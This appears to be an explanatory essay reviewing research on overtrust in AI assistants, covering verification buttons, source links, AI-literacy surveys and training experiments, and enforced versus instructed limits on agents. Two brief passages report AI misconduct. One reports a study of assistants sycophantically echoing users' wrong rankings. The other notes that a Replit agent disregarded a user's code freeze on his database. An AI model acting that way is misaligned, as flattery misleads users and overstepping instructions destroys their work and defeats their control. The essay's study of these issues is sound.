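In one experiment, some participants could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and others had to click it before they could continue. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and the rest had no way to check. Nearly half of those who had the choice checked. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and the icon alone did not reduce it.

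People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry reports the result for both buttons together. Because every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones. It should if the checking tool is accurate, but the tool can be wrong, as it was for the Louisiana lawyer who checked her citations with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw.

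Outside feedback seems to matter even for people who have noticed an assistant's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), false claims from an unhelpful assistant persuaded participants less often than true claims from a helpful one. But without feedback on who had been right, participants trusted the two assistants equally in the final round. They may have been sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

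Links to sources may also reduce overtrust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from Theta, a fictitious AI system. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In ordinary use, though, most people don't seem to open the sources.

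Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Bo and colleagues did this by leaving out the final answer. On the logic questions, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell from 56% to 37%. The share of right advice they followed fell from 66% to 58%, though that drop could be due to chance. On the jars, where any move towards the advice counted as following it, the share fell from 85% to 57% for bad advice and from 91% to 67% for good advice. The extra step made people use the advice less, but there was little sign that they got better at judging it.

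Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with a user 100 times and is right 95 times. At the rates for the logic questions, leaving out the final answer would lead her to accept about one fewer wrong answer, but also about eight fewer right ones. If the chatbot were right only half the time, she would accept nine or ten fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones. Extra steps therefore suit tasks where the AI often errs or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than missing a right one. For other tasks they are mostly a nuisance, and participants in all three altered conditions found the advice less helpful.

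### Whether people who know more trust AI less

*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed 568 American undergraduates in the spring of 2024. The students answered 14 questions about generative AI, then rated on a five-point scale how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks. The researchers gave each task to three chatbots, five times each, and converted the results to the same scale. They counted a student's rating as an overestimate if it was more than one point too high.

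Students who knew more overestimated chatbots' abilities less often. Students who scored one unit higher on knowledge, roughly the gap between an average student and one in the top sixth, overestimated chatbots on a share of tasks that was 6.35 percentage points smaller, on average. Among students with equal knowledge, those who used chatbots more overestimated them slightly more. For the task of listing five words with two As each, 84% of students thought a chatbot was very likely to succeed, but chatbots at the time usually failed.

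The link between knowledge and overestimation is fairly strong for a survey, but it doesn't cover underestimation. Someone who doubted that chatbots could do anything would never overestimate them but would still be badly calibrated. Computer science students underestimated the chatbots on 15% of tasks, compared with 12% for other students.

Blanchard and colleagues report that, in a study by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, partly because they were more likely to see it as magical. But in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees with greater AI literacy used AI more often, perhaps because regular use takes skill and opportunity as well as enthusiasm.

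Other work has found that people with more AI literacy judge their own performance with AI less accurately. This need not contradict the undergraduate survey, because estimating what a chatbot can do is different from estimating how well you do with its help.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of a certain kind of question right. Tom knows little about AI and finds it magical. He is keen to use the chatbot, expects 90% of its answers to be right, and copies them unchanged, so he overestimates his own results by 10 points. Maya has studied language models. She correctly expects 80% from the chatbot and is less eager to use it. But she thinks her prompts and her ability to spot errors raise her own results to 97%, when they raise them only to 82%. She overestimates her results by 15 points, more than Tom does, even though she understands the chatbot better.

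This is only one way to interpret the results, none of which shows that teaching people about AI would change how they use it. The undergraduates who knew more about AI may have been more careful, or more interested in technology. Only an experiment that teaches some people and not others can separate these explanations.

### What happens when researchers teach people

Teaching has had mixed results in tests. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils improved how they used an LLM in a science task, at least in the short term.

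*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested the effect of teaching people AI literacy and prompt writing. Participants produced rankings with an AI's help. Their mistakes tended to spread into the AI's replies, which made its advice worse and lowered the quality of the final rankings. After the teaching, the AI copied users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but mistakes still spread.

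Teaching users could change the AI's answers, because a user's own words are part of the context window. Someone ranking items who writes "I think the compass matters most, do you agree?" makes the AI more likely to agree. Asking for the AI's ranking before giving one's own avoids some of this, and that habit is much easier to teach than the mathematics of next-token prediction.

Even extensive training doesn't make people immune to bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for half of the physicians, and this half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other. But the trial had no untrained group, so it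 can't show whether the training prevented a larger drop.

Lessons may work better when they teach people something they can do during the task. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of where an AI fails helped people find errors, but such descriptions go out of date. A 2024 lesson warning students that models miscount letters would not help much with a model that counts them correctly. The habit of opening a source before relying on a medical claim should stay useful for longer.

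### Whether knowing it is a program protects people

Some critics think even good teaching would miss the real problem. 4TU. Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from a group of Dutch technical universities, opens with ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The post argues that people need to know a chatbot is a mechanism, but that this knowledge doesn't protect them from harmful attachment, because the problem often lies in what they want.

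Kara, in an article for a Munich institute on AI ethics, gives the related reason that our social instincts "don't switch off just because we know a machine is 'only code'". The sycophancy experiment gives this some support, because the stronger labels lowered people's trust but none of the labels made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for.

The ELIZA story is weak evidence that the secretary mistook the program for a person. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary is a person. She may have wanted to keep her words from Weizenbaum, whatever she thought of the program.

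Knowing how a chatbot works can guide what people do even when it doesn't change how they feel about it. A user can find a chatbot sympathetic and still look up the dose it recommends. In the experiment with videos about LLMs, explaining LLMs as machines made people somewhat less likely to accept Theta's answers when it contradicted itself. This knowledge helps with factual questions, where users can look up the answer, but it is less help to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night.

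In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) want designers to address the cause of overtrust. They argue that the resemblance to human conversation makes LLMs convenient but also activates misleading ideas about AI. Liao and Sundar's results suggest that a less conversational style would make false health claims less convincing. But in a larger experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people trusted a plain chatbot about as much as a humanlike one. A plainer style might therefore reduce overtrust in some claims, but people who like the conversation would enjoy it less.

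### Mistakes about answers and mistakes about control

All of these remedies concern what an AI tells people. A user who believes an invented citation needs a source they can open or a sign that the answer is doubtful. Wording that matches the model's confidence looks like a promising way to signal doubt, though Steyvers and colleagues tested it only on short sets of questions.

Jason Lemkin's problem at Replit was different, because his code freeze was only an instruction. Removing the agent's access to his database would have protected it, whatever he believed about language models, while checking the agent's answers more carefully would not have. An enforced control is more reliable than any warning or lesson because it works even when the user isn't paying attention.

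Users still have to understand such controls, because they often decide whether to switch them on. Someone who thinks the instruction "never delete anything" is a hard limit has no reason to set a permission too. An agent's settings page could mark each limit as "the agent has been asked to do this" or "the software blocks this". Anthropic's developer documentation already makes this distinction, but most users never open it.

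None of the experiments above tested whether telling users which limits are enforced makes them safer. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed cover reliance on advice, search results and generated text, not an agent's permissions. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed ways to reduce overreliance and suggest changes to models, interfaces and user education. Their suggestions include statements of a model's goals and limitations, but not labels that separate enforced limits from written requests. The case for such labels therefore rests on how agents work and on incidents like Lemkin's.

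Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving people an agent, a folder of files and a list of limits, some enforced by software and some only written as instructions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see labels showing which limits were enforced. Everyone would then predict what would happen if the agent tried to break each limit, and decide which files to back up before giving it a risky task. If the labels worked, people who saw them would back up more of the files that only an instruction protected, without wasting time on files the agent couldn't change. The test should also include a partial control, such as a sandbox that protects other folders but not the project itself, because the words "the software blocks this" could also give people a false sense of security.
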